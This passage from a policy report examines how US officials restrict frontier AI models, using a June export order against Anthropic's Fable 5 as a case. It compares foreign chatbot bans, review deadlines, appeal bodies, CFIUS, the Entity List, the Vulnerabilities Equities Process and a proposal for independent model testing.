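The government has good arguments for withholding some information, especially working jailbreaks and intelligence sources. Advance public notice of a ban could also prompt hostile users to copy as many of a model's answers as they can before access ends.

These arguments mostly concern withholding information from the public, and the case for withholding it from the developer is much narrower. Anthropic already had Amazon's report and knew more about Fable 5 than any official did, so hiding the technique from Anthropic would not have protected anything. The table lists what officials might reasonably withhold from each audience.

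| Part of the statement | From the developer | From the public |
|---|---|---|
| Power used | Nothing | Nothing |
| Facts found | Intelligence sources, names of people under investigation | The same, plus the jailbreak method until a fix is in place and the developer's trade secrets |
| Standard applied | Secret test questions | Secret test questions |
| Why lesser measures fail | How officials know that a user evades blocks | The same, plus details of the safeguards |
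| What would end the restriction | Secret test questions | Secret test questions |

The court cases suggest that agencies often need less secrecy than they claim. After the ruling in *Ralls*, the government handed over a large volume of unclassified evidence and claimed privilege over parts of only two documents, according to Mondaq. The Pentagon's lawyers said they did not plan to rely on any classified evidence against Luokung. These cases are a bit skewed as a sample, because companies are more likely to sue, and to win, when the government's case is weak. An agency with a strong secret file may never have to defend it in public. DJI's blacked-out section may reflect a finding that depends on secrets.

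De Mooy would let officials classify specific technical findings but not the existence, duration or outcome of a review. That seems about right for most cases, except when an announcement would ruin an investigation, such as one into a spy inside a laboratory. Delaying the announcement briefly would solve that problem.

### Orders in Italy, South Korea and Australia

Governments abroad restricted chatbots before Washington did, and some quickly gave their reasons. The Italian and South Korean orders came from independent data protection regulators, which apply privacy statutes and rarely need intelligence reports. The Australian direction, which came from a government department, was the least well explained of the three, and it is the closest in subject to the American cases because it concerned security.

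On March 30, 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, limited ChatGPT's processing of personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Its president signed the order alone because the matter was urgent. The published order was short but named specific problems. OpenAI had not told people how it used their data and had no evident legal basis for collecting it to train its models. ChatGPT also gave inaccurate information about people, and OpenAI did not check that users were at least 13. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it was doing about these problems, and it blocked Italian users in the meantime.

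On April 11 the Garante published a list of conditions, most of them due by the end of April. OpenAI had to post a privacy notice, change its legal basis for processing personal data, let people object to the use of their data and ask users their age. It met enough of the conditions to restore ChatGPT on April 28, about four weeks after the shutdown. In December 2024 the Garante announced a fine of €15 million over the same conduct. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The court did not decide whether the emergency order had been justified.

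The Garante arguably acted too hastily in 2023, since problems with privacy notices rarely need to be fixed within hours. But it wrote down its objections on the first day and its conditions for lifting the order within two weeks. Anyone could check whether OpenAI had met the conditions, and other developers could see what the authority would expect of them.

Published reasons are of little use to a company that denies the regulator has any authority over it, as the Garante's order against DeepSeek shows. On January 28, 2025, the Garante asked the two Chinese companies behind the chatbot what data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. On January 30 the Garante called the answers completely insufficient, used the same GDPR power to limit the processing of Italian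 users' data and opened an investigation. It gave its reasons but did not publish a list of steps like the one for OpenAI. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores, though people could reportedly still reach the website.

South Korea's privacy act allows its Personal Information Protection Commission to examine a service and recommend corrections. The commission found early on that DeepSeek's app fell short on transparency and sent data to third parties, and it recommended a suspension. DeepSeek agreed, and new downloads stopped on February 15, 2025, though existing users could keep using the app. The commission announced and explained the suspension two days later.

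In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent personal data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent. The data included the text of prompts, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The commission recommended that DeepSeek have the transferred prompts deleted, establish a legal basis for future transfers abroad and publish its privacy policy in Korean. Downloads resumed on April 28. Because DeepSeek agreed to the suspension, it was legally much closer to the White House's request to OpenAI over GPT-5.6 than to an export order. The commission still published its reasons and the corrections it wanted, which shows that informal requests can be made public.

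On February 4, 2025, the head of Australia's Department of Home Affairs directed federal government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and devices and to block new installations. She issued the direction under the Protective Security Policy Framework, the government's internal security rules. The published reason was little more than her conclusion, after a threat and risk analysis, that DeepSeek posed an unacceptable level of security risk. The government did not publish the analysis, and the direction set no conditions that DeepSeek could meet to have it lifted. Agencies had to report their compliance, but private users could keep the app.

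Short reasons are easier to accept when a government is only managing its own computers, because a customer owes a supplier little explanation. But the wording is very close to the "unacceptable risk" in Lutnick's letter, which had far wider effects. The foreign cases are therefore good evidence that officials can act within days and still give reasons, but weak evidence that they will do so when the reason is national security.

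### A reasoned version of the June letter

A better letter to Anthropic could have fitted on one page. In the sketch below, the test results, the finding about foreign intelligence and the standard are invented, because the government has not published the real ones.

> The Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence for exports of Claude Fable 5 under 15 CFR 744.22(b). An attached note explains why the Bureau treats remote access as an export. On June 11 the government learned of a way to bypass the model's safeguards, and government testers reproduced it on June 12. The model completed 20 of 40 hacking tasks with its safeguards off, none with them on and 14 with the bypass. The best public model completed 6. Anthropic disputes, in the attached reply, that the bypass is serious. The Bureau finds an unacceptable risk when a bypass restores more than half of the blocked ability, the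 result exceeds what public models can do, and a foreign military intelligence service is seeking access. The evidence that such a service is seeking access is in a classified annex, which cleared Anthropic staff may read. Blocking accounts in the countries of concern would not be enough, because this service uses accounts elsewhere. Blocking the bypass would be enough on its own, but Anthropic estimates that this will take two weeks. The Bureau will withdraw this requirement when CAISI has made 300 varied attempts with the bypass and all have failed. The requirement does not cover Claude Mythos 5, which the bypass does not affect.

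Officials could have published everything here except the annex, the test tasks and the confidential parts of Anthropic's reply. Customers would have known roughly how long to wait, and other developers could have run the same comparison on their own models.

The main value of such a letter comes from having to draft it. To write the second paragraph, an official would have needed test results for other models. If Anthropic's later results are right, the figure for the best public model would have been as high as the one for the bypass. Those figures would not have met the standard in the third paragraph, and Lutnick would have had no basis for this order. He might still have had grounds to act over Mythos 5 if he believed that a company with ties to China had access to it, but he would have had to state them in a separate letter, with its own facts, and Anthropic would have known which accusation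 to answer.

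## Time limits, conditions for lifting an order, and appeal

If officials promise to lift a restriction after 300 failed attacks on a model but set no deadline for running the attacks, the company can wait indefinitely. Lutnick's June letter was to last "until further notice". The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka observes that the letter took effect immediately, with no litigation window and no administrative process. Anthropic could apply for a licence, but BIS's *Annual Report to Congress* gives an average processing time of 62 days for the roughly 30,500 applications handled in 2025. The controls ended after 18 days because the two sides reached an agreement. If the talks had stayed deadlocked, the controls could still be in force.

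### Hearing the developer before or after

Officials can hear the developer before they restrict a model or soon afterwards. If they wait, the public is exposed to any real danger until the hearing ends. Restricting the model first avoids that exposure, but users lose access for the same length of time even if the danger turns out not to be real.

Let p be the chance that the danger is real, H the harm the model would do each day (beyond what other available models already allow), and C the cost of each day offline. Acting first is better when:

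p × H > (1 − p) × C

Suppose that H is $50 million, C is $10 million and officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that the danger is real. The left side is $5 million and the right side is $9 million, so officials should hear the developer before acting. If a second tester reproduces the finding and the chance rises to 20 per cent, the figures become $10 million and $8 million, and officials should act before the hearing. Nobody can estimate these numbers precisely, but the example shows why a few hours of testing can settle whether the hearing should wait.

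How fast attackers can collect what they need from the model matters more than how fast they can use it. A novice might take months to follow a dangerous recipe in a laboratory, but could copy it in an afternoon and would still have it after the model was switched off.

The calculation also assumes that a later order would stop the harm. That is roughly true of a hosted model, since Anthropic took both of its models offline within five hours of receiving the letter, but nobody can recall published weights. With the same figures and a 10 per cent chance of danger, delaying publication for a two-day hearing has an expected cost of $18 million. Publishing the weights has an expected cost of $5 million a day for as long as attackers find the model useful, so the total passes $18 million by the fourth day. A short hold on unpublished weights is therefore defensible on evidence too weak to justify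 taking a hosted model offline. Once the weights are published, an order does so little that officials have hardly any reason to skip the hearing.

When a hosted model is not yet on sale, officials can normally hear from the developer before acting, because the public is not exposed to the model in the meantime. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets for AI* calls for public criteria that define a notice period before an order takes effect and a process for appealing or narrowing the order. A notice period suits most cases, but the criteria would need an exception for emergencies.

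### Temporary denial orders

BIS already has a procedure for issuing orders without a hearing, although Lutnick did not use it in June. eCFR's *Temporary denials* (2026) lets an assistant secretary of commerce bar a person from exporting to prevent an imminent violation of export law. The official has to define the violation and explain publicly, as far as security allows, why there was no hearing. The order lasts at most 180 days. The person can appeal at any time to an administrative law judge, who has ten working days to recommend a decision. The head of BIS then has five working days to accept, reject or change the recommendation. The order stays in force during the appeal.

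Lutnick could hardly have used this procedure against Anthropic, because the company was not about to break any export rule that plainly applied to its models. But the procedure shows that the bureau can act immediately and still publish its reasons, set an expiry date and allow an appeal.

The time limit on temporary orders from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is weaker in practice than on paper, because there is no limit on the number of renewals. BIS only has to request each renewal at least 20 days before the order expires. According to the Federal Register, BIS first issued a temporary order against Mahan Airways, an Iranian airline, on March 17, 2008. In October 2025 it renewed the order again, for an extended period, citing a pattern of apparent violations. Each renewal may have been justified, but the order has now lasted more than 17 years.

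There is little evidence on how fast the appeals are. PolicyRisk's *Belgium Man Loses Long-Ended Export Ban Appeal* (2026) reports that Hans De Geetere appealed in February 2026 against an order that had expired three years earlier. The judge recommended dismissing the case as moot, but did so after three months instead of within ten working days (Federal Register, 2026). The case was not very urgent, because the order had already expired. The judge works for the Coast Guard, which hears these appeals for BIS. The Coast Guard is part of the Department of Homeland Security, and parts of that department had no funding for most of the period.

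### Clocks and defaults

De Mooy wants the pre-release review to have a maximum length, after which the developer may release the model by default. Officials who want to restrict it for longer would have to invoke a specific legal power and state their grounds. She points out that for GPT-5.6 nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended.

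The default matters because a deadline may not be binding if missing it has no consequence. *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, by the law student Moloney (2025), cites the steel tariff case *Transpacific Steel v. United States* as an example of judges scrutinising a missed deadline. But the Federal Circuit ruled for the government in that appeal, letting President Trump double the tariff on Turkish steel even though the statutory period for acting had passed.

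Some laws set a default outcome if officials don't act by a deadline, even in fields where mistakes can be deadly. An American drug company can usually begin a clinical trial 30 days after filing its plans unless the Food and Drug Administration objects. The Attorney General can authorise emergency surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but it must stop after seven days unless a judge has approved it.

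Default release is much safer for hosted models than for published weights. If officials miss the deadline for a hosted model and find a serious danger the next day, they can still issue an emergency order. For weights, a better default would be to let the developer offer the model on its own servers while officials use one final, fixed extension to finish the review. If the extension ends without a finding, the developer could publish the weights.

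De Mooy also wants every review to end in one of five outcomes:

- release
- release with conditions
- limited deployment
- a delay of fixed length to gather more evidence
- restriction under a named legal power

Officials would have to give written reasons for each outcome, tied to published standards. A closed list of outcomes stops them from keeping a company in talks indefinitely. The fourth outcome is a possible loophole because officials could choose it repeatedly, so the rule should allow it only once.

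An order against a model already on sale needs an automatic expiry date and a stricter standard for renewal than the one for temporary denial orders. That standard could require officials to present a finding they did not have when they issued the order. A new test showing that a dangerous flaw can still be exploited should count as such a finding. Otherwise, the order could lapse because the developer had done nothing to fix the flaw.

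### Foreign investment review

CFIUS, the committee that reviews foreign takeovers, is a good American example of a security review with fixed stages. It has 45 days to review a proposed deal and can take another 45 to investigate it. In extraordinary circumstances it can extend the investigation once, by 15 days. If it refers the deal to the President, he has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. These statutory limits add up to at most 120 days.

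CFIUS received 207 full notices of deals in 2025 and investigated 114. It cleared 15 deals with conditions that the companies accepted or it imposed, and the President issued orders against two. Over ten years, the President decided only nine of 2,263 cases. When the committee finds a risk, it is much more likely to negotiate terms than to seek a ban.

Officials mostly use the time they are given. The median was 45 days for cases that closed in the first stage and 91 days for those that went to investigation. The second figure is slightly over the limit because a deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day.

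Companies can also restart the clock by withdrawing a notice and filing again. They did so with 25 per cent of notices in 2025, up from 20 per cent in 2024 and 18 per cent in 2023, according to Clifford Chance (2026). Most companies that withdrew wanted more time to consider the committee's terms after learning that it saw a security risk. Withdrawal is formally voluntary, but a company that refuses may face a ban. Resubmission could extend a 30-day AI review to 60 days in the same way, so a rule should allow at most one resubmission of the same model.

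The committee's deadlines also pause when government funding lapses. Three lapses between October 2025 and April 2026 paused them for more than 120 days in total. This is tolerable when two companies are waiting to merge. But if an order has already taken a product off the market, the time to expiry should keep running, so that a budget dispute in Congress doesn't prolong the harm to the developer and its customers.

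Another feature worth copying is that once the committee clears a deal, neither it nor the President can normally reopen the case unless the companies gave false information or broke their agreement. Lutnick gave Anthropic no such assurance in June.

### Getting off the Entity List

The Entity List names foreign companies and other parties that cannot receive certain American goods and technology without a licence. Kharon counted 3,396 entries. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides who is listed. Under BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* (2024), the committee adds an entry by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

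This makes removal much harder than listing. Suppose that four departments vote independently and each has an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal. A listing would get the three votes it needs about 82 per cent of the time, but a removal would get the four it needs only about 41 per cent of the time.

A listed company can ask for removal in writing. The committee must vote within 30 days after its chair circulates the request, unless the members unanimously agree to wait, but the rule sets no deadline for circulating it. A department that loses the vote can appeal to a higher board and eventually to the President. The company cannot appeal within the government, and the reply it receives only has to include the decision and a statement that it is final.

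Moloney finds that companies often wait years for removal. Hefei Bitland, a Chinese technology company, joined the list in July 2020 and left it in October 2024. Three other companies were each listed for about three years. These periods may include time before a company asked to be removed, or time it needed to change its conduct, so they don't show how long the committee spent on each request. The official explanation for removing Hefei Bitland mentioned only information that BIS had received and the committee's review, so other companies can't learn from it how to get removed themselves.

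Companies are rarely removed from the Entity List. The law firm Miller & Chevalier counts one removal in 2025, against more than 140 additions, and none in the first half of 2026. The Commerce Department removed a Turkish company in August, according to Learn Laws' *U.S. Commerce Department Removes Turkish Entity From Export Control Entity List* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks Input on Entity List Removal Requests* (2026) reports that the department expects about 20 requests for removal or changes from companies on this list and a related one. If that estimate is roughly right, requests rarely succeed. BIS's annual report doesn't include the number of requests it receives, grants or refuses.

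De Mooy describes written reasons, a way to get a restriction lifted and an appeal to another authority as minimum rights in other regulated fields, including export controls, but the Entity List does not fit that description. Moloney would replace the 30-day deadline with a more realistic one, because thorough security investigations take time. This would be more honest, but it would not help a company whose request goes unanswered. The committee would have a reason to finish its review if the deadline obliged it to vote again, by majority, on the original listing.

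### Partial measures and their conditions

A total shutdown is often unnecessary because officials can have the developer block certain requests, reserve risky functions for verified customers or cap the number of answers each customer can get.

The restriction has to be one the developer can enforce. Maldonado (2026) notes in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time. If Lutnick had granted the exemption for named organisations on June 12 instead of June 26, many American defenders could have kept access to Mythos 5 throughout.

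Partial measures can also last much longer than the problem they address. At the end of 2025 CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions, and had ended only 23 that year. Conditions on AI models should expire on a fixed date, as orders do. The developer should also be able to report that it has met a condition and get an answer within a few days. If officials don't dispute the report in that time, the restriction should end.

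### Who could hear an appeal

The quickest appeal is to another official in the same agency, who knows the subject but may work for the person who made the decision. For temporary denial orders, an outside judge hears the appeal, which partly solves this problem, but the head of BIS can reject the judge's recommendation. In Anthropic's case, the head of BIS would have had to overrule Lutnick, his superior, to grant an appeal.

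An interagency board has more independence, since other departments can outvote the one that issued the order. But all the departments answer to the same President. Commerce Secretary Lutnick also chairs the cabinet-level board for export disputes, so he would have to step aside from an appeal against his own letter.

Courts are the most independent reviewers, but they have little technical expertise and their speed varies. Judge Lin blocked the Pentagon's February measures in March, and Xiaomi waited about two months for its first ruling. The D.C. Circuit took almost seven months to rule on Anthropic's other designation. Legion LegalTech's suit over the June order had hardly begun when Lutnick withdrew the order.

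A specialist tribunal could consist of judges and engineers who hold security clearances, serve fixed terms and can meet within days. It would probably be the best of the four options for AI, but no such tribunal exists, and there may be too few cases to keep one busy.

| Body | Speed | Technical expertise | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same agency | Days or weeks, if a rule sets deadlines | Good, if its testers take part | Weak |
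| Interagency board | About a month | Good, with help from the NSA and national laboratories | Moderate |
| Specialist tribunal | Days or weeks | Strong, if engineers are members | Strong, if members have fixed terms |
| Court | One to seven months in recent cases | Weak without an adviser | Strongest |

For the first few weeks of an emergency, the most practical choice is an outside judge with a cleared technical adviser, who makes a recommendation to an interagency board. The developer should still be able to go to court, especially if the restriction continues beyond those weeks.

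### A timetable for an emergency order

The timetable below applies to a hosted model already on sale. It assumes the developer appeals on the first day after the order.

| Day | Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Officials issue an order with written reasons, including why there was no hearing, and restrict as little as will stop the danger | Temporary denial orders; the partial easing of June 26 |
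| 1 | The developer gets the unclassified evidence, replies and appeals | *Ralls v. CFIUS*; the one-day limit is new |
| 3 | Officials hear the developer and consider a narrower order | Atlantic Council, which sets no date |
| 7 | The order lapses unless a senior official who did not issue it confirms it, with reasons | Emergency surveillance, where a judge does this |
| 11 | The outside judge recommends a decision | Temporary denial orders, in ten calendar days instead of working days |
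| 16 | An interagency board decides, choosing from the closed list of outcomes | Temporary denial orders for the five days; De Mooy for the list and the separate authority |
| 23 | Last day for officials to request an extension, based on new findings | Temporary denial orders, with less notice and a stricter test |
| 30 | The order expires and full access returns, unless the board has extended it | De Mooy's default; the length of the review in Executive Order 14409 |
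| 45 | Any extension ends | The single 15-day extension in CFIUS investigations |

If officials wanted to restrict the model after day 45, they would have to use an ordinary procedure with notice and a hearing beforehand.

On this timetable, the June order would have needed confirmation by June 19 and a final decision by June 28, and it could have run until July 12 without an extension. Lutnick withdrew it on June 30, so the timetable might not have brought Fable 5 back much sooner. But an official who had not signed the letter would have had to examine the evidence in the first week, when the talks were deadlocked, and customers would have known from the start how long the shutdown could last.

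### Delay by developers and rushed findings

A default release gives developers a reason to stall, because a company with a dangerous model could send incomplete files, answer questions slowly and wait for the deadline. The usual remedy is to start the clock only when the submission is complete and pause it while the developer has questions to answer. CFIUS can reject a notice if it is incomplete or the parties don't respond, and it rejected three notices in 2025.

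Officials could abuse this power by repeatedly asking for more documents. They should have a few days to list what is missing, after which the time limit starts. This check need not take long, since CFIUS accepted formal notices in 3.44 working days on average in 2025, well within its ten-day limit. Under an emergency order, a developer that withholds evidence should lose days from its own appeal, and the board could treat the refusal as grounds for an extension.

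Deadlines may also produce weak findings. Testers who run out of time may restrict a harmless model as a precaution or let a dangerous one through. This is a serious risk when the testing centre has as few staff as CAISI. A single extension helps with the hard cases, but only more testers will help if every case runs late.

Still, the open-ended order in June did not produce a strong published finding either. A deadline would at least have required officials to put a finding in writing, even a weak one, and the developer could then have challenged it.

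## What the executive can commit itself to without a new law

Without an act of Congress, the President could order his officials to publish criteria, give written reasons and put expiry dates on restrictions. Making officials keep such promises in a crisis is much harder.

Administrations sometimes have good reasons to limit their own discretion. Mastrodimos (2023), who studied the deadlines that agencies set for themselves, thinks administrations do this to make their policies outlast them and to convince companies that they mean to enforce their rules. Voluntary review adds another reason, because a developer is more likely to hand over an unreleased model if it trusts officials to answer on time.

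### Regulations and the Accardi rule

A formal regulation is the strongest promise an agency can make by itself, because courts make an agency follow its own regulations until it changes them. This rule is named after Accardi, an Italian immigrant whom the government wanted to deport in the early 1950s. Regulations let the Board of Immigration Appeals decide independently whether he could stay. According to Quimbee's *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy*, the Attorney General circulated a list of deportation targets that included Accardi shortly before the board ruled against him. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) that the Attorney General could not dictate the board's decision while his own regulations gave the board that choice. The ruling gave Accardi only a hearing on whether the list had influenced the board, and he eventually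 lost.

An agency must follow its own regulations even when a statute gives an official complete freedom. Congress had let the Secretary of State dismiss diplomats "in his absolute discretion", but the department's regulations set out a procedure. In *Service v. Dulles*, summarised by FindLaw, the Secretary dismissed a diplomat on the day a loyalty board ruled against him, without making his own decision on the record. The Supreme Court held the dismissal invalid. Export law also gives officials wide discretion, and a regulation could narrow it in the same way.

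Courts are less strict about other documents. They let an agency relax procedural rules that exist mainly for its own convenience, unless the change seriously harms someone. Gray (2014), in *Manual Override*, found that no federal appeals court treats the Social Security Administration's internal appeals manual as law, and that the courts disagree on how far to hold the agency to it. But clear wording can bind an agency even without a formal regulation. In *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration*, as summarised by LexPlug, two agencies had agreed to run a crime prevention programme jointly. A memorandum, a manual and a Federal Register notice all provided for joint decisions, so the court held that one agency could not cancel a grant alone.

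The Accardi rule is harder to use against an export order, because companies normally enforce an agency's regulations through the Administrative Procedure Act, from which export controls are largely exempt. In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp* (1998), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traced the Accardi rule to the constitutional guarantee of due process, which the exemption cannot remove. He added that not every breach of an agency's own rules violates the Constitution. A developer could use this ruling, but it is only one trial judge's view. The exemption also makes deadlines harder to enforce. Mastrodimos reports that most courts treat the deadlines in an agency's regulations as mandatory, but suits over missed deadlines usually rely on the same Act.

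A regulation would still have made a difference in June. If BIS had adopted a rule in May requiring any is-informed letter about an AI model to state the facts behind it and to expire after 30 days, Lutnick would have had to comply or publicly amend the rule. BIS could amend it quickly. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which it had published four months earlier and had not yet formally repealed.

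### Charters, committees and reports

An administration can also publish a charter, a plain document explaining how officials will decide. Nabavi Noori, writing in the Yale Law Journal, argues that such guidance has to bind an agency's staff to some extent, or managers could not use it to supervise them. A charter can therefore change how officials behave even if no judge would enforce it. Outsiders can hold officials to the charter only if they can read it. In September, a coalition of more than 25 members, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish its framework, according to Stan.

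An advisory committee adds people who can object in public. Federal law requires such committees to have a charter, a balanced membership and mostly open meetings. But an administration can dissolve a committee it created by choice. President Biden set up the Cyber Safety Review Board by executive order in 2021 to investigate major hacks. The Trump administration dismissed its members in January 2025, while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American telephone companies.

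Officials could also promise to report to Congress or to an inspector general, a department's internal watchdog, whose office is created by statute. An inspector general who finds an especially serious problem reports it to the head of the department, who must pass the report to Congress within seven days. Inspectors general cannot reverse a decision, and the president can remove them. President Trump removed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice that the law requires. A judge later ruled the removals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

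The table ranks these commitments from strongest to weakest. Reports rank above committees because their recipients hold offices the President cannot abolish.

| Commitment | If officials ignore it | How an administration can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | A court can overturn the decision, though less reliably for export controls | Publish a repeal, sometimes without inviting comments |
| Duty to report to an inspector general or Congress | People with legal powers of their own can investigate | Revoke the order that created the duty |
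| Advisory committee | Members can object in public | Dissolve it or let its charter lapse |
| Published charter | Companies and reporters can point out the breach | Replace it at any time |
| Unpublished framework | Outsiders rarely find out | Change it at any time |

An administration can combine several of these, as President Biden did in Executive Order 14086 in 2022. The order created a complaint process for foreigners who think American intelligence agencies have spied on them unlawfully, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes the procedures. A regulation set up a Data Protection Review Court, whose judges come from outside the government and hold security clearances. They hear from a cleared advocate for the complainant's interests, and their rulings bind the intelligence agencies.

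An appeal body for AI orders could work in much the same way as the Data Protection Review Court, except that it would need to tell developers the reasons for a decision. People who complain to the court never learn whether anyone spied on them. The court survived the change of president in 2025, probably because American companies depend on it to bring Europeans' data to the United States. The European Commission allows these transfers partly because the court exists.

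### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the nearest American precedent for a public procedure with secret contents. When a government agency discovers a software flaw that the maker doesn't know about, it can tell the maker, so the maker can fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. Agencies use the VEP to choose between the two.

The government created the process in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. A lawsuit forced the release of the first charter in 2016, and the White House published a new one in November 2017. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* explains the procedure. The agency that finds a flaw submits it with a recommendation to disclose or withhold it. A secretariat has one business day to inform the other agencies, which have five days to describe how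 either choice would affect their work. If they disagree, a board votes. After a decision to disclose, the agency normally has seven business days to tell the maker. After a decision to withhold, the board reviews the flaw every year, or within a day if it learns that criminals or a foreign government are using it.

The 2017 charter puts ten departments and agencies on the board, including the Defense Department and the CIA, which use security flaws, and Commerce and Treasury, which mostly worry about the companies exposed to them. An agency that loses a vote can appeal through the National Security Council. The charter sets a presumption in favour of disclosure and lists the criteria for each decision. Officials ask how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much damage it could do, and whether they could get the same intelligence another way.

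The public charter is good evidence that the White House could publish its AI framework without helping an enemy. It covers some of the government's most closely guarded tools, yet anyone can read its criteria, membership and deadlines. The board would also suit AI reviews, because a vote would give other agencies more influence. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director only has to consult them before deciding which models are covered, and the NSA has its own interest in models that are good at hacking because hacking is part of its work.

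Compliance has been much less encouraging. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that from 2010 to 2013 only the NSA reviewed the flaws it knew about, and not in the way the charter prescribed. The charter was secret, so nobody outside could complain. The public version also has large exemptions for flaws that agencies buy under a non-disclosure agreement or get from a foreign government on similar terms.

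Reporting is the only part of the process that Congress has written into law. Under 50 USC 3316a, the Director of National Intelligence must send the intelligence committees a classified report every year on how many flaws agencies submitted, disclosed and excluded. Intelligence agencies must also tell the committees within 30 days if they significantly change how they decide which flaws to submit. In 2022, Congress added a requirement to publish an unclassified appendix with the number of flaws disclosed and the number since patched.

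By early 2025 only one appendix had appeared, although Zero Day reports that the duty to publish dates from 2018. ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is three short paragraphs long. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws that year, 29 of them new and 10 that had come up in earlier years. The number patched is "unknown" because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. A gap in the statute may explain some of the missing years. The Director can skip a report if Congress has already received the same information in another form, and the duty to publish covers only appendices attached to reports under the statute.

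Readers also learn little from the figure of 39 without knowing how many flaws agencies kept secret. Officials used to say that they disclosed more than 90 per cent of the flaws they reviewed. If that was true in 2023, the board considered at most about 43 flaws and kept no more than four. If agencies disclosed only half, they kept 39. The appendix is consistent with either rate. The public would face the same problem if officials published only the number of AI models they had cleared.

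The process may also be too slow for the amount of work AI creates. In *After the Flood*, Jason Healey and Michael Daniel (2026) argue that it has to change because AI will soon lead to the discovery of far more flaws. An AI charter would need regular revision for a similar reason.

### The Federation of American Scientists' proposal

Mingyan (Iris) Liu wrote the most detailed plan for improving Executive Order 14409 from within, which appears in the Federation of American Scientists' October paper and its *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026). Liu would leave the final decision with the NSA director but have someone else do the testing, and would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

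The testers would be federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Liu also names centres run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. A review would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmark.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a centre. The developer gives the centre access directly.
3. The centre tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
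4. The centre sends its sponsor a classified report. For each standard, the report states that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or that the result is undetermined, and it explains the methods and their limits.
5. The NSA director uses the report to decide whether the model is covered.

The plan copies FedRAMP, the government's security programme for cloud services, in which independent assessors test a service and a federal official decides whether to accept the risk.

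Liu estimates that the testing would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that, with a one-year pilot as a cheaper start. It would take 38 to 58 staff-years annually, of which 20 to 30 would go on 15 to 30 evaluations and the rest on secure facilities and reports. Each evaluation would take about one staff-year, or roughly 12 people working full time through a 30-day review. The annual total is less than 1 per cent of the 6,053 staff-years that Congress lets the Defense Department buy from such centres each year. Liu calls these figures hypothetical because the department does not publish what comparable projects need.

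The obvious alternative is to give the work to CAISI. Liu answers that CAISI has too little money and staff to meet a 30-day deadline, and that the order keeps authority with national security agencies. The argument about money is weak, since even the low estimate for the first year is twice CAISI's current funding, and CAISI could use the same money to hire testers. The argument about authority is stronger, because an NSA director may well trust a laboratory that already does classified work more than a civilian office whose leadership keeps changing.

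For trusted partners, Liu wants NIST to publish criteria after a public comment period, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). A partner would have to:

- do important work for critical infrastructure and name a specific use for the model
- be able to keep its access secure
- bring a public benefit that matches its commercial advantage
- log its use and accept responsibility for it

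The developer's customers could be chosen as partners, but not because they are customers. Officials would review partners periodically. Liu estimates the cost at $2.5 million up front and under $1 million a year afterwards, which is very little given that the list can determine which companies get a new model first.

Liu's cautionary example is the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which CISA founded in 2021 to share information with companies. CISA never published clear criteria for joining, and the first members were mostly large firms such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. CISA's advisory committee later urged it to explain how others could join.

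The security criterion could exclude some of the organisations that most need help. A rural hospital with one IT employee probably cannot protect access to a powerful hacking model. NIST could let such a hospital qualify through a security firm that runs the model for it. The criterion on commercial advantage would be hard to apply, because officials would have to compare a bank's head start with a benefit that nobody has measured.

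The plan would make errors in testing less likely, but it would do little for a developer who thinks officials have made one. The centre's report stays classified, and Liu gives the developer no right to see or answer it. Liu also does not explain what the NSA director should do with an "undetermined" result, which may be common when the tests are small. The centre could settle some of these cases by running more tests within the 30 days.

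### De Mooy's five questions

De Mooy focuses on what outsiders can find out. Her test is whether a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress can answer five questions about the review.

| Question | What De Mooy would require | The 2026 review so far |
|---|---|---|
| What makes a model covered? | Public categories of capability, a standard of evidence and an account of how the NSA director decides | A classified benchmark and an unpublished framework |
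| How long can the review last, and what happens then? | A maximum length, then release by default | Up to 30 days of testing, with no stated default |
| Who gets access, and by what criteria? | Published criteria | Officials clear partners in emails that the government has withheld |
| What can a developer do about a wrong decision? | Written reasons, a way out of the restriction and an appeal to another authority | No published procedure |
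| What will the public learn, and when? | Annual statistics, reports to Congress and prompt notice of any restriction | No regular reports |

The review does badly on all five, though the 30-day limit is half an answer to one of them.

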